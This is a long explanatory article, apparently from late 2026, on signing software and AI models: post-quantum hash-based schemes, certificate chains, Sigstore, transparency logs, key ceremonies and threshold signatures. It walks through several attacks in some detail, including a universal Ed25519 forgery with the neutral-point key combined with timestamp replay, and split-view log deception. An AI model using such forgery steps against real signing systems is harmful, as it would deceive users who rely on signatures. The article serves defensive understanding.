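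LMS and XMSS shrink the signature by splitting the message's hash into larger digits and giving each digit a chain of hashes. With digits from 0 to 15, the signer signs a 9 by hashing a secret nine times. The verifier hashes the result six more times and should get the published end of the chain. Anyone could turn the 9 into a 10 by hashing once more, so the signer also signs a checksum that falls whenever a digit rises. A forger who raised a digit would therefore have to lower the checksum, which requires running the hash function backwards.

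To sign more than once, the signer creates many one-time keys, say a million, and hashes them together in pairs until a single hash remains. That hash is the public key. Each signature includes the 20 intermediate hashes that connect its one-time key to the public key.

LMS and XMSS are "stateful", meaning the signer must record which one-time keys have been used. A server restored from an old backup may have an outdated record and use a key twice, and an attacker can then forge signatures. The schemes suit organisations that sign rarely and under tight control, such as makers of firmware (the software built into devices).

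With SLH-DSA, the signer doesn't have to remember which keys it has used. The smallest version has 2^63 positions, and the signer picks one pseudorandomly for each signature. The key at each position can safely be used a few times, so an occasional repeat does no harm. Nobody could compute a single tree of that size, so SLH-DSA stacks seven layers of smaller trees, and one-time keys in the upper layers sign the trees below them. This layering makes the signatures large. Signing also takes about two million hash computations in the smallest version, though verification is fast.

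| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Besides a hash function, relies on |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | elliptic curves |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | module lattices |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | module lattices |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | nothing |
| SLH-DSA-128f (faster signing) | 32 | 17,088 | nothing |
| LMS (about a million signatures) | 56 | 1,772 | nothing |
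| XMSS (about a million signatures) | 68 | 2,820 | nothing |

The last column shows why cautious designers like hash-based schemes. RSA, Ed25519 and ML-DSA can be broken through either the hash function or the additional mathematics, while a hash-based scheme depends only on its hash function. Hash functions also lack the algebraic structure that Shor's algorithm exploits. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, reduces a search through 2^256 possibilities to about 2^128 steps, which is still out of reach. Nobody has proved that any hash function is secure, but John Rompel showed in 1990 that secure signatures of any kind require functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

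A few extra kilobytes make no difference to an AI model of several hundred gigabytes. They matter more on the web, where a browser may need several signatures before a page loads. Google therefore plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates. A certificate authority signs one hash that covers a large batch of certificates, and each website uses a short list of hashes to prove that its certificate is in the batch.

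### Deadlines

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that gave US government agencies until 2035 to finish moving to replacement algorithms. For high-value and high-impact systems, Matishak and Martin report earlier deadlines of 2030 for encryption keys and 2031 for digital signatures.

The December warnings have made those dates look late. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that 1 January was already a deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's newer list of algorithms. From that date, new equipment for national security systems generally has to support the list, which requires ML-DSA-87 for general signing and also allows LMS and XMSS for software and firmware. The NSA warned that hardware bought now without post-quantum protection could be expensive to replace later. Where ML-DSA is not yet possible, the agency advises RSA with 3,072-bit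 keys or P-384 for the root keys at the top of a certificate system.

Companies have also moved up their deadlines for adopting replacement algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, starting with critical systems. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, has moved its deadline from 2029 to the end of 2027. Signatures are being replaced more slowly than key agreement. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade* (2026), 73% of human connections to Cloudflare already use post-quantum methods to agree on encryption keys, but those connections still rely on older signatures to prove a website's identity.

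Chrome's deadline gives the web about fifteen weeks to drop P-256 authorities, and the change will be harder for other systems. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found the curve in 16 of the 19 root certificates behind signed caller ID in the United States, all valid until 2035 or later. Replacing the certificates would not be enough, because the token on each call uses ECDSA with P-256 and a P-384 key cannot sign it. Every phone company's systems would first have to support a second algorithm. Hurst also found P-256 in 21 of the 24 unexpired roots for mobile driving licences. The organisation that runs the internet's root directory of names is due to create its first P-256 key on 30 April 2027, six weeks after Chrome's cut-off, under a plan made before the warnings. Signed AI models have the same problem where publishers use Sigstore's default P-256 keys.

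### Two signatures on one file

A publisher who doesn't fully trust either the old or the new mathematics can use both. CIRG encourages combining schemes with different foundations. Valsorda recommends a key type that does this in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. It combines ML-DSA-44 with Ed25519, so a forger has to break both lattice and elliptic-curve cryptography.

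Signing with two algorithms protects against a break in one of them only if the verifier requires both signatures. If the verifier accepts either one, a forger needs to break only the weaker algorithm and can leave the other signature out. During a transition, a publisher may still need to attach both signatures so that old devices can check the one they support. The second signature doesn't protect those devices, but newer devices can require both.

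The choice of algorithms to combine also matters. If 256-bit curves are broken, a combination of ML-DSA and Ed25519 is only as strong as ML-DSA against anyone who has the curve attack. Ed25519 would still protect against someone who found a flaw in ML-DSA but didn't have that attack. Combining ML-DSA with SLH-DSA would protect against a break in either curves or lattices. Their smallest signatures total 10,276 bytes, which a software release or a treaty text can easily accommodate.

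### Keeping old signatures checkable

Once an algorithm is broken, a verifier can no longer tell a genuine old signature from a recent forgery, as Stevens noted of MD5. An archive's owner can solve this by proving that the signature existed before anyone could forge it.

A timestamp, a third party's signed statement that a given hash existed at a given time, provides the proof. But the timestamp is itself a signature and will age too, so the archive has to renew it:

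1. A ministry signs a document with ECDSA in 2026 and obtains a timestamp.
2. While ECDSA still counts as safe, the archive bundles the document, the signature, the certificates and the first timestamp. It then obtains a new timestamp on the bundle from a service that uses ML-DSA.
3. If confidence in ML-DSA declines, the archive adds the second timestamp to the bundle and obtains a third with some newer algorithm.
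4. A reader in 2060 checks the newest timestamp first and then works backwards, confirming that each older signature existed while its algorithm was still sound.

The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007, defines two types of renewal. If only the timestamp's signature algorithm is weakening, the archive can timestamp the old timestamp. If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to hash the original documents again with a stronger one, because a forger might otherwise substitute a different document with the same old hash. An archive can combine the hashes of millions of files in a tree and obtain a single timestamp for all of them, which keeps the work manageable.

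Some services do not rely on a timestamp signature. Surety, an American company, began printing a combined hash of its customers' documents in the *New York Times* in the 1990s. To backdate a document, a forger would have to find one that matches the printed hash or alter every library's copy of the newspaper.

Timestamps have to be renewed before the signature algorithm is broken, and outsiders may not know when that happened. If an intelligence agency could already forge P-256 signatures in 2015, as Wang suspects, a timestamp from 2026 would not rule out a forgery by that agency. It would rule out forgeries by anyone who learned the method after the timestamp was made. Archives that hold P-256 or Ed25519 signatures therefore have good reason to renew their timestamps now rather than wait for Anthropic and OpenAI to publish the details.

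## How a verifier learns whose key it is

If an AI model, its signature and the public key for checking it are all on the same web page, a valid signature proves almost nothing about where the model came from. An attacker who controls the page can create a key pair, sign a malicious model and post the public key under the developer's name. To rule this out, the recipient needs some other way to learn whose key it is.

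### Four ways to get the right key

A manufacturer can build the key into the product. Sony's public key was inside the PlayStation 3 when it left the factory, and each release of OpenBSD contains the public key for checking the next one. The user has to trust whoever supplied the console or the first copy of the software, but nobody on the network can swap the key afterwards. This works well between a product and its maker, but it can't cover every developer whose software a laptop's owner might install, and a built-in key can be hard to replace.

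A verifier can also accept the first key it sees, remember it and raise an alarm if it changes. Programs for logging in to remote computers have relied on this method, called "trust on first use", for decades. The tools for the Go programming language do something similar with hashes. As Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains, they store each package's hash at the first download and check later downloads against it. The user has to assume that no attacker supplied the first key or hash. Later alarms are also ambiguous, because a developer who replaced a lost key looks the same as an impostor.

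Users of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, vouch for each other's keys by signing them. If Ana has checked Ben's key in person and Ben has signed Chloe's, Ana's program can accept Chloe's key without the two women meeting. Ana has to trust Ben's care as well as his honesty, since he may have signed Chloe's key after a glance at an email. GnuPG, a free version of PGP, therefore lets users rate how much they trust each person to check keys. By default it accepts a key that one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people have signed.

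This "web of trust" never spread far beyond enthusiasts. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda calls it impractical and says that spam killed the main network of servers for fetching PGP keys. The network's replacement is a central database that confirms email addresses and does not use the web of trust.

The fourth method is the certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities and signs certificates. Operating systems and browsers come with a list of authorities they accept. The user doesn't need to know anybody, but has to trust every authority on the list, because any of them can generally issue a certificate for any name. Some have been careless. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, reported in October that one private key at eMudhra, an Indian authority, was the number 4. One engineer found it "bonkers that no one noticed",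 as quoted in *Compromised TLS Certificates* (Schneier, 2026).

The list of authorities is itself a set of built-in keys. Certificates let a verifier use a few dozen or a few hundred of these keys to confirm who owns millions of others.

### A certificate chain from root to file

Take an invented company, Heron Software, that sells a program for Windows. Heron has paid a certificate authority to check its company records and issue it a certificate. Four signatures are involved:

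- The authority's root certificate contains its name and public key. The authority signed it with the matching private key, which proves nothing, since anyone can sign a certificate for themselves. Windows accepts it because Microsoft put it on the list.
- An intermediate certificate contains a second public key of the authority's, for everyday use. The authority signed it with the root key, which can then stay offline in a safe.
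- Heron's certificate contains the company's name and public key, a start date, an end date and the permitted uses. The authority signed it with the intermediate key.
- Heron signed the program with its own private key.

Heron attaches its own certificate and the intermediate one to the program. When a customer opens the file, Windows works upwards:

1. It hashes the program and checks Heron's signature with the public key in Heron's certificate.
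2. It checks the signature on Heron's certificate with the key in the intermediate certificate.
3. It checks the signature on the intermediate certificate with the root key.
4. It looks for the root on its own list.

Windows also has to check the other fields at each step. Heron's certificate must permit code signing. Microsoft's licensing certificates were not properly restricted in this way, and the makers of Flame exploited that. The intermediate certificate must carry a mark that allows its holder to issue certificates, and Heron's certificate must not carry it. If Windows did not check for that mark, Heron could issue a certificate in Microsoft's name that chained to a genuine root.

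Most certificates of this sort follow X.509, a standard of the International Telecommunication Union. Chainguard's *An introduction to Fulcio* compares them to passports, in which a trusted authority links information to an identity. Like passports, certificates also expire.

### How a signature outlives its certificate

Heron's certificate might last a year, but customers may keep installing the program for ten. Once the certificate expires, Windows cannot determine from the signature alone whether Heron signed the program in 2026 or a thief signed it in 2031 with a key from a discarded laptop. Heron could get a new certificate each year and re-sign all its old programs. Sigstore's *Security Model* points out that this takes long-term planning and requires people to keep their private keys safe for years.

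A timestamp is easier. Heron sends a hash of its signature to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time, signs the result and sends it back. Heron attaches this signed timestamp to the program. Windows can then compare the certificate's dates with the timestamp instead of today's date, so a signature from 2026 remains valid in 2036. The thief can still sign with the old key in 2031, but an honest timestamp authority will give that signature a 2031 date, which is after the certificate expired.

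The timestamp covers the signature because a timestamp on the program alone would show only that the program existed at that time, and Heron might have signed it later. A signature is normally valid for just one file, so fixing the date of the signature also fixes the date of the file. (A flaw in Sigstore, described below, broke this assumption.) The verifier also has to trust the timestamp authority, which has its own certificate and chain, because a dishonest authority could backdate a signature.

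### Keyless signing with Sigstore

Volunteers who write free software rarely buy certificates, and many have no good place to keep a private key for years. Sigstore offers them "keyless" signing. The name is slightly misleading, since the signer does use a key, but only for a few minutes. Suppose Ana wants to sign a file as ana@example.org:

1. **Login token.** Ana logs in with an account at, say, Google or GitHub. The login provider issues a token, a short signed statement that contains Ana's email address, the provider's name, an expiry time and the intended recipient, Sigstore. Because the token names its recipient, Sigstore cannot use it to log in somewhere else as Ana.
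2. **One-use key.** Ana's program creates a key pair and signs the identity in the token with the private key. Without this proof of possession, people could obtain certificates for other people's public keys and claim their signatures.
3. **Certificate.** The program sends the token, the public key and the proof to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. According to Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview*, Fulcio downloads the provider's public keys, checks the token and the proof, and prepares a certificate with Ana's address, the provider's name and the public key. It submits a draft to a public log of certificates and receives a signed promise to include it. The finished certificate contains this promise and expires after about ten minutes.
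4. **Signature.** Ana's program signs the file and deletes the private key.
5. **Record.** The program sends the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log. Originally Rekor supplied a signed time as well. In the current redesign, which Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced, the program gets the time from a separate timestamp authority.
6. **Verification.** The recipient tells the verifying program whom to expect, namely ana@example.org with a login from Google. The program checks that the certificate matches this and leads to Fulcio's root, that the signature is valid for the file, that the logs contain the certificate and the signature, and that the signing time falls within the certificate's ten minutes.

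The recipient has to name the provider as well as the address, because a careless provider might let a stranger register an account under Ana's address.

Verifying programs also need the right keys for Fulcio, Rekor and the timestamp authority. Sigstore distributes these through The Update Framework, a system for delivering keys and software. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes a root of trust with five offline keys, kept in different places and organisations, three of which must sign any change. The chain for Ana's file therefore starts from keys that came with the software, as Heron's does.

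Leaving out any of the checks in the last step can be dangerous. Version 2.0.0 of Sigstore's Java client stopped comparing the time in the log with the certificate's dates. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-48791*, somebody who had copied a one-use key from a developer's computer could then keep using it with the expired certificate. Before versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4, Sigstore's command-line program, Cosign, could accept a genuine log record that belonged to another file, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-22703*. A key thief could have used this to sign malicious software without leaving a record of it.

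Yan-Cheng Chang argued in a preprint, *How to Use Sigstore without Sigstore*, that most of this machinery is unnecessary. In Chang's first proposal, Ana has the login provider put her public key in the token, then publishes the token in place of a certificate. Sigstore objected that providers change their keys often and may delete old ones, so nobody could check the token a few years later. Many large providers also don't let users add anything to the part of the token that would hold the key, and publishing a token is risky if another website doesn't check whom it was meant for. Chang's second proposal, to replace Rekor with a timestamp authority, works, and Sigstore recommends it for companies that don't want a public record of what they sign. Those companies have to trust a different third party and lose the chance to discover false signatures in the log.

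### What moves to the login provider and the build service

Ana no longer has a key that a thief could use for years, but she now has to protect her account instead. A valid signature shows that someone "successfully authenticated" as ana@example.org at that time, in Sigstore's words, and that could be a thief with her password. An attacker who took over the login provider could sign as any of its users, and one who took over Fulcio could sign as anyone. Sigstore recommends two-step login but has to leave that choice to each signer.

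Fulcio also relies on the provider's servers for the keys it uses to check tokens. Debian's *CVE-2026-49478* reports that versions of Fulcio up to 1.8.5 followed redirects from those servers to other sites, so a malicious or compromised provider could plant false keys.

In many projects, no person logs in. A build service such as GitHub Actions runs a script that turns the source code into a finished package and then signs it. The token and the certificate both identify the script and the repository (the project's online folder of code). Anyone who can change the script, or slip malicious code into the repository before it runs, gets a genuine signature on the result. *Security model and considerations*, from the documentation of PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, therefore tells projects to limit who can start these scripts. It describes a valid signature as proof that someone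 had access to an identity when the package was built, and leaves users to decide whether to trust that identity. Users could also apply trust on first use, and look more closely if a package that always came from one repository starts coming from another.

Repository names can also change hands. npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, lets a package's owner authorise a GitHub repository to publish new versions. Some owners had authorised repositories whose names they later abandoned. In October 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reported that anyone who claimed such a name could publish to the package without stealing a key or password, and that this affected more than 1,500 packages. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that GitHub now cancels an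 authorisation that has not been validated after 48 hours.

### Transparency logs

Fulcio can issue a false certificate by mistake, or because somebody has stolen a login token. Sigstore can't prevent all such cases, so it publishes every certificate in a transparency log, where the supposed owner can find it. Outsiders can detect deletions and changes in this log, whereas the operator of an ordinary database could delete entries unnoticed.

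The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the same pairwise hashing that hash-based signatures use. With eight entries it looks like this:

```
                      root
           ┌───────────┴───────────┐
         h1234                   h5678
     ┌─────┴─────┐           ┌─────┴─────┐
    h12         h34         h56         h78
  ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐     ┌──┴──┐
  h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7    h8
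```

Here h1 is the hash of entry 1, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and so on up to the root. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. The log's operator regularly signs the current root together with the number of entries. Valsorda calls this signed snapshot a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 6, the log supplies h5, h78 and h1234, and the verifier rebuilds the path to the top:

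1. Hash entry 6 to get h6.
2. Hash h5 and h6 to get h56.
3. Hash h56 and h78 to get h5678.
4. Hash h1234 and h5678, and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If the results match, entry 6 was in the tree when the operator signed the checkpoint. To fake a proof for a missing entry, the operator would have to find different inputs with the same hashes. (Logs also hash entries and inner nodes with different prefixes, so that nobody can pass off an inner node as an entry.)

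The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, and each new level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A proof for a log with eight entries needs three hashes, and a proof for a log with 2^30 entries, about a billion, needs only 30. At 32 bytes per hash, those 30 hashes take up 960 bytes. The signer can attach the proof and the checkpoint to the file, so the verifier can check both without contacting the log.

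A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a verifier kept the checkpoint from when the log had six entries. Its root is the hash of h1234 and h56. To show that the eight-entry tree extends the six-entry one, the log supplies h1234, h56 and h78. The verifier hashes the first two and should get the old root. Then it hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, hashes h1234 with h5678, and should get the new root. If the operator had altered entry 3 in the meantime, h1234 would be different and could not produce both roots.

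This works only if somebody still has the old root. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* advises users of a log to keep copies of past roots, because an operator could otherwise change an entry and recalculate the whole tree.

Go strengthens trust on first use with a public log of package hashes. Google records the hash of every package version it sees, and Go's download tool requires an inclusion proof before it accepts a package. An attacker can't quietly give one developer a bad first copy, because its hash has to appear in the log. Google also plans Merkle Tree Certificates for websites, which build such a log into the certificates themselves and should be in production by about the end of 2027, according to Ristić (2026) in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*.

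### Two histories and independent witnesses

A dishonest log operator can still keep two trees. Suppose an attacker has obtained a false certificate in Ana's name and the operator is an accomplice. Both trees start with the same seven entries. The operator shows the victim a tree where entry 8 is the false certificate, but when Ana checks for misuse of her name, she sees a tree where entry 8 is something harmless. The operator signs both roots.

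The victim receives a correct inclusion proof, and Ana finds nothing suspicious. Later consistency proofs also work for each of them, provided that the operator extends both trees and never mixes them up. Ana and the victim could expose the fraud by comparing roots, since no consistency proof can connect the two trees, but they probably don't know of each other.

Independent servers called witnesses make the comparison for them. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it saw from each log. When the operator submits a new checkpoint with a consistency proof, the witness checks the proof and adds its own signature, a cosignature. Once a witness has signed the victim's version with eight entries, it won't sign Ana's, because neither tree extends the other. The specification *tlog cosignature* requires the verifying program to get cosignatures from a set number of witnesses, a quorum, before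 it relies on an inclusion proof.

A larger quorum makes it harder for an operator to get two different trees accepted. With five witnesses and a quorum of two, the operator could show one tree to two honest witnesses and the other tree to two more, and both trees would pass. With a quorum of three, at least one witness has to sign both trees, so the operator needs one dishonest witness. With a quorum of four, any two quorums share at least three witnesses, and all three would have to be dishonest. But a quorum of four can't be reached if two witnesses are offline.

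Witnesses compare only hashes. Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* gives the example of a firmware log, whose witnesses cannot tell whether the firmware in an entry is genuine.

The network of witnesses is still new. Sigstore promised witnessing when it announced Rekor v2, and NVIDIA's documentation now describes witnessing as part of the log. Google runs several witnesses, but Transparency.dev warns that some are for development only and that nobody should rely on them. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists others, labelled "testing" and "staging", from an independent operator. How much protection a quorum gives depends on whether enough separate organisations run witnesses they intend to keep online.

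Witnesses also do little to prevent small lies about the time. Sigstore's *Security model* says that Rekor's operator could forge a time within a short window much more easily than over a long one, since few outsiders will have seen a checkpoint in between. A short window is enough to matter when a certificate lasts only ten minutes, which is a good reason to take the time from a separate authority.

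### A log needs readers

Neither proofs nor witnesses stop an attacker with Ana's password from getting a certificate and signing malware. The logs will accept both entries, and the malware will pass every check. The attack leaves a permanent public record, but, as Valsorda writes, "tlogs are useless without monitoring." If Ana reads the logs, she will find a signature she didn't make and can raise the alarm.

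Only Ana, or someone who knows what she has signed, can recognise the false entry. A company whose build service signs hundreds of files a day would have to compare the log with its own release records, because a forged entry from a hijacked script looks like any other. The alarm also comes too late for anyone who installed the malware in the first hour, because they have already run it.

Tools for monitoring signature logs have lagged behind tools for signing. Sigstore's rekor-monitor watches the Rekor log for a chosen identity, and Trail of Bits spent part of 2025 preparing it for everyday use. Anyone with a GitHub repository can run it, but must set it up themselves. Trail of Bits suggested a subscription service with a simple web form as the next step. Go users already have such a service, GopherWatch, which notifies them about new versions of packages.

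A monitoring program can miss new log entries if it doesn't check how old a checkpoint is. Valsorda built a small log of encryption keys as a demonstration and later noticed that its monitor had this flaw. A dishonest operator could have kept showing a user last month's checkpoint to hide every entry added since. The fix took 15 lines of code, which check the time in the witnesses' cosignatures.

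Public logs also reveal who signs what and when. Valsorda's log would have published every user's email address, so he replaced each address with a kind of hash that only the operator can compute but anyone can check. Ana can still look up her own entries, but spammers can't collect addresses from the log.

### The Sigstore flaw of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the software security company Chainguard described a way to make a ten-minute Sigstore certificate last indefinitely. The method worked because Sigstore accepted a public key that it should have refused. Ed25519 was sound, and the method is unrelated to the undisclosed mathematical weaknesses that the US government had warned about the day before.

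That key was the neutral point (also called the identity point). Ed25519 checks that S·B = R + h·A, where A is the public key, B is the curve's fixed base point, and h is a hash that depends on the file. When A is the neutral point, h·A drops out and the check becomes S·B = R, which no longer involves the file. RustSec's *Ed25519 identity public keys permit universal signature forgery* (2026), an advisory about the same mistake in another library, gives the simplest solution, S = 1 and R = B. Together these values form a 64-byte signature that is valid for every file.

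On its own, this key would do an attacker little good. A person who can log in as Ana can get a certificate for an ordinary key and sign whatever they like for ten minutes. The trouble came from the timestamp. Sigstore's timestamps cover the signature, and a date on the signature normally fixes the date of the file. Here one signature fits all files. An attack would have gone roughly as follows:

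1. The attacker steals one of Ana's login tokens.
2. The attacker sends it to Fulcio with the neutral point as the public key. The proof of possession is no obstacle, because the fixed signature is valid for that message too.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate in Ana's name. Within ten minutes, the attacker obtains a timestamp on the fixed signature.
4. A year later, the attacker writes a malicious program and attaches the old certificate, the fixed signature and the old timestamp. The signature is valid for the new program, and the timestamp falls within the certificate's ten minutes.

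If Ana had changed her password and ended every session in the meantime, it would have had no effect. A dismissed employee could have done the same with a token from their last day at work. Anyone who had a copy of the certificate and the timestamp could have done it too, because no private key is involved.

A verifier that requires a Rekor record would have forced the attacker to log each new program under Ana's name, where a monitor could find it. The record would not have exposed the false date, because Rekor v2 entries carry no signed time.

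Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* stresses that neither the unusual key nor the timestamp design was broken on its own, so tools that test one code base at a time missed the combination. The company found the flaw with a system in which AI models probe running software and engineers review the results. It reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day. The public advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, followed on 3 December.

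Users still have to install the fixes, since an old verifier may accept a certificate that Fulcio issued before the repair. Fulcio's log contains every certificate and its public key, so investigators should be able to find out whether anyone used the flaw by searching the log for the neutral point.

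## Storing, sharing, replacing and revoking signing keys

Sigstore lets a volunteer discard a signing key after ten minutes, but someone must protect Sigstore's own root keys for years. Certificate authorities and device makers also have to protect long-lived keys. Guarding a key is harder than guarding cash because a thief can copy the key and leave the original in place, and the owner may not notice until forged files appear.

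### From creation to destruction

A careful organisation creates an important key in a key ceremony. Staff follow a written script in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection, while witnesses check each step. The signed record includes the new public key and should let the organisation show later that nobody copied or swapped the private key.

The private key usually stays in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that creates keys inside itself. A computer sends the module a hash and gets back a signature, but never receives the key. Before a key leaves the module for backup or use at another site, the module encrypts it, a step known as wrapping, so that only another module can decrypt it. Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and software makers agree on common rules, has required hardware protection for the private keys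 of all publicly trusted code-signing certificates.

The key's owner also needs a rule for whose requests the module will carry out. ICANN, which runs the internet's root directory of names, keeps the modules for its top signing key in safes at two American sites. To use a module at either site, at least three of that site's seven appointed volunteers must bring the keys to the boxes that hold the module's smartcards.

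To replace a key, the owner publishes the new public key while verifiers still trust the old one, and retires the old one after everybody has had time to switch. The owner has to prepare the replacement before any theft, because a thief with the old key can also sign an announcement of a "new" key, and verifiers cannot tell which announcement is genuine. OpenBSD prepares by shipping each new key one release early.

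When a signing key is retired, the owner erases the private key and every backup, because a thief could use a forgotten backup just as well as the original. Signatures already made with the key can still be verified.

### How a ceremony produced the number 4

The weak keys at eMudhra, the Indian certificate authority, came from a ceremony on 30 April 2025. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the company's explanations, which give roughly this sequence:

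1. The HSM created sound elliptic-curve keys for new intermediate certificates.
2. eMudhra planned to move these keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, for customers who must keep data in those regions. The staff therefore rehearsed the transfer. A script wrapped each key, unwrapped it and loaded it back into the module.
3. The module now held two keys under the same label for each certificate, and the reloaded ones contained different data.
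4. The staff requested certificates for the reloaded keys by mistake. eMudhra's root signed the certificates, and the company also sent the requests to Sectigo, another authority, for a second signature.

The reloaded private keys should have been random 384-bit numbers. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports that three of them were 4, 56 and 115. An attacker could find numbers this small by counting.

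The error went unnoticed for 18 months and through two independent audits. Comparing the public key in each certificate with the one the module first created would have exposed it the same day. eMudhra has hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate why the reloading changed the keys, which is still unclear.

A second problem emerged in November. According to The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026), the company found that its script had exposed RSA private keys in a computer's ordinary memory during an HSM transfer. Any program able to read that memory could have copied the keys, which an HSM is supposed to prevent.

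### Were the eight keys compromised?

The maintainers of the Go programming language blocked the first eight certificates on 19 October 2026. The Go team's *Go 1.27.3 and Go 1.26.10 are released* mentioned only "specific security concerns around their operation". Later statements from people who handled the incident show that the problem was much more serious than careless paperwork, which the team's wording could also have described.

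A week later, the Go team's *Our Response To The eMudhra Key Disclosure Incident* explained that anyone could recover the private keys in microseconds. The researcher who alerted the team had supplied certificates signed with the recovered keys so that the team could test its fix. The team had kept its first announcement vague to give other defenders time before attackers worked out what was wrong. Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, written for Mozilla, also described the private keys as compromised.

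An outsider had all eight private keys. The best evidence is a short message in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) that the original reporter, Wayne, signed with each of them. Anyone can check these signatures against the public keys in the certificates. According to Greig, eMudhra's chairman told the public that there had been no compromise or data breach. It may be true that nobody broke in, but the keys could be obtained without a break-in.

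It is less clear whether criminals used the keys. The main browsers accept a website certificate only if it appears in a public log, and *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* found no log entries for these intermediates from before the flaw was known. That rules out attacks on those browsers, but much other software doesn't check the logs. Two of the eight certificates were for code signing, and Windows doesn't require log entries for those. The count in AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026) covers one week, and some of the attempts may have come from administrators testing their own systems.

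### Misusing a key without stealing it

An HSM signs any hash an authorised computer sends, without checking what the hashed file does. In 2012, attackers broke into an Adobe server that was authorised to request signatures and used it to get malicious programs signed as Adobe's. Adobe found no evidence that the private key had left the HSM. The hardware still helped, because the attackers could sign only while they had access to the server. With a copy of the key, they could have continued signing after Adobe locked them out.

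Requiring several people to approve each signature doesn't stop an attacker who can alter what they all see on screen. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 after attackers altered the web page on which its staff reviewed transfers. The approvers saw a routine transaction, but their devices signed one that gave the attackers control of the funds.

A software signing service can protect itself better by building the program again on a separate machine and refusing to sign unless the hashes of the two builds match. Similarly, an official approving a treaty text could compute its hash on a second computer and compare the two hashes before signing.

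### Splitting a key into shares

Adi Shamir, the S in RSA, published a way to divide a secret among several people in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three directors should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random number, here 4, and uses it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 7 + 4x mod 11

The secret is the value at x = 0. Each director receives the value at another point:

- Director 1 gets f(1) = 11 mod 11 = 0.
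- Director 2 gets f(2) = 15 mod 11 = 4.
- Director 3 gets f(3) = 19 mod 11 = 8.

Two points determine a line. Directors 2 and 3 see that the value rises by 4 per step, so they go back two steps from 4 to get 4 − 8 = −4, which is 7 mod 11. As a formula, the secret is 3·f(2) − 2·f(3). Directors 1 and 2 would use 2·f(1) − f(2), which also gives −4.

One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Director 2 knows that the line passes through 4 at x = 2, but exactly one such line exists for each possible secret from 0 to 10. If the secret were 0, for example, the slope would be 2. All eleven secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power the director has. A real scheme works the same way with a prime of about 77 digits. If recovery should take three people, the owner uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

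Secret sharing works well for backups. It is less suitable for everyday signing because the directors have to reassemble the key on a computer before using it. Malware on that computer can then copy the complete key.

### Signing without reassembling the key

A threshold signature avoids this weakness. Ed25519 is well suited to it, because the second half of its signature, S = k + h·a, only multiplies the private key a by a public number and adds the nonce k. Each director can do that with a share, and the results add up to the right answer. Here is how directors 2 and 3 would sign with the key above, in a toy version where all arithmetic is mod 11:

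1. Director 2 picks the secret nonce 3 and director 3 picks 5. They exchange the points 3·B and 5·B, which add up to R = 8·B.
2. Both compute h, the hash of R, the public key and the message. Say it is 6.
3. Director 2 computes 3 + 6 × (3 × 4) = 75, which is 9 mod 11. Director 3 computes 5 + 6 × (−2 × 8) = −91, which is 8. The factors 3 and −2 come from the recovery formula.
4. They add 9 and 8 to get 17, which is 6 mod 11. The signature is R and 6.

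Someone with the whole key and the nonce 8 would have computed 8 + 6 × 7 = 50, which is also 6 mod 11. The verifier sees an ordinary signature and can't tell that two people made it. Neither director has revealed their share of the key, because the secret nonces hide the shares. The directors can also create their shares jointly at the start, so the complete key never exists anywhere.

The IRTF published FROST, a scheme of this type, in 2024. It gives each signer two nonces, which blocks an attack that combines many concurrent signing sessions. ECDSA is more awkward to split because it divides by the nonce. ML-DSA is also more awkward, because the signers may need several attempts to produce a signature.

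The extra safety costs time. The signers have to exchange messages before they can finish, which takes a fraction of a second between servers but may take a day if each signer is a person who has to read the document first. It can also make signing impossible at times. If each director is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting enough of them at a given moment is:

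| Rule | Chance of being able to sign |
|---|---:|
| One holder of the whole key | 90% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 97.2% |
| All 3 of 3 | 72.9% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99.1% |

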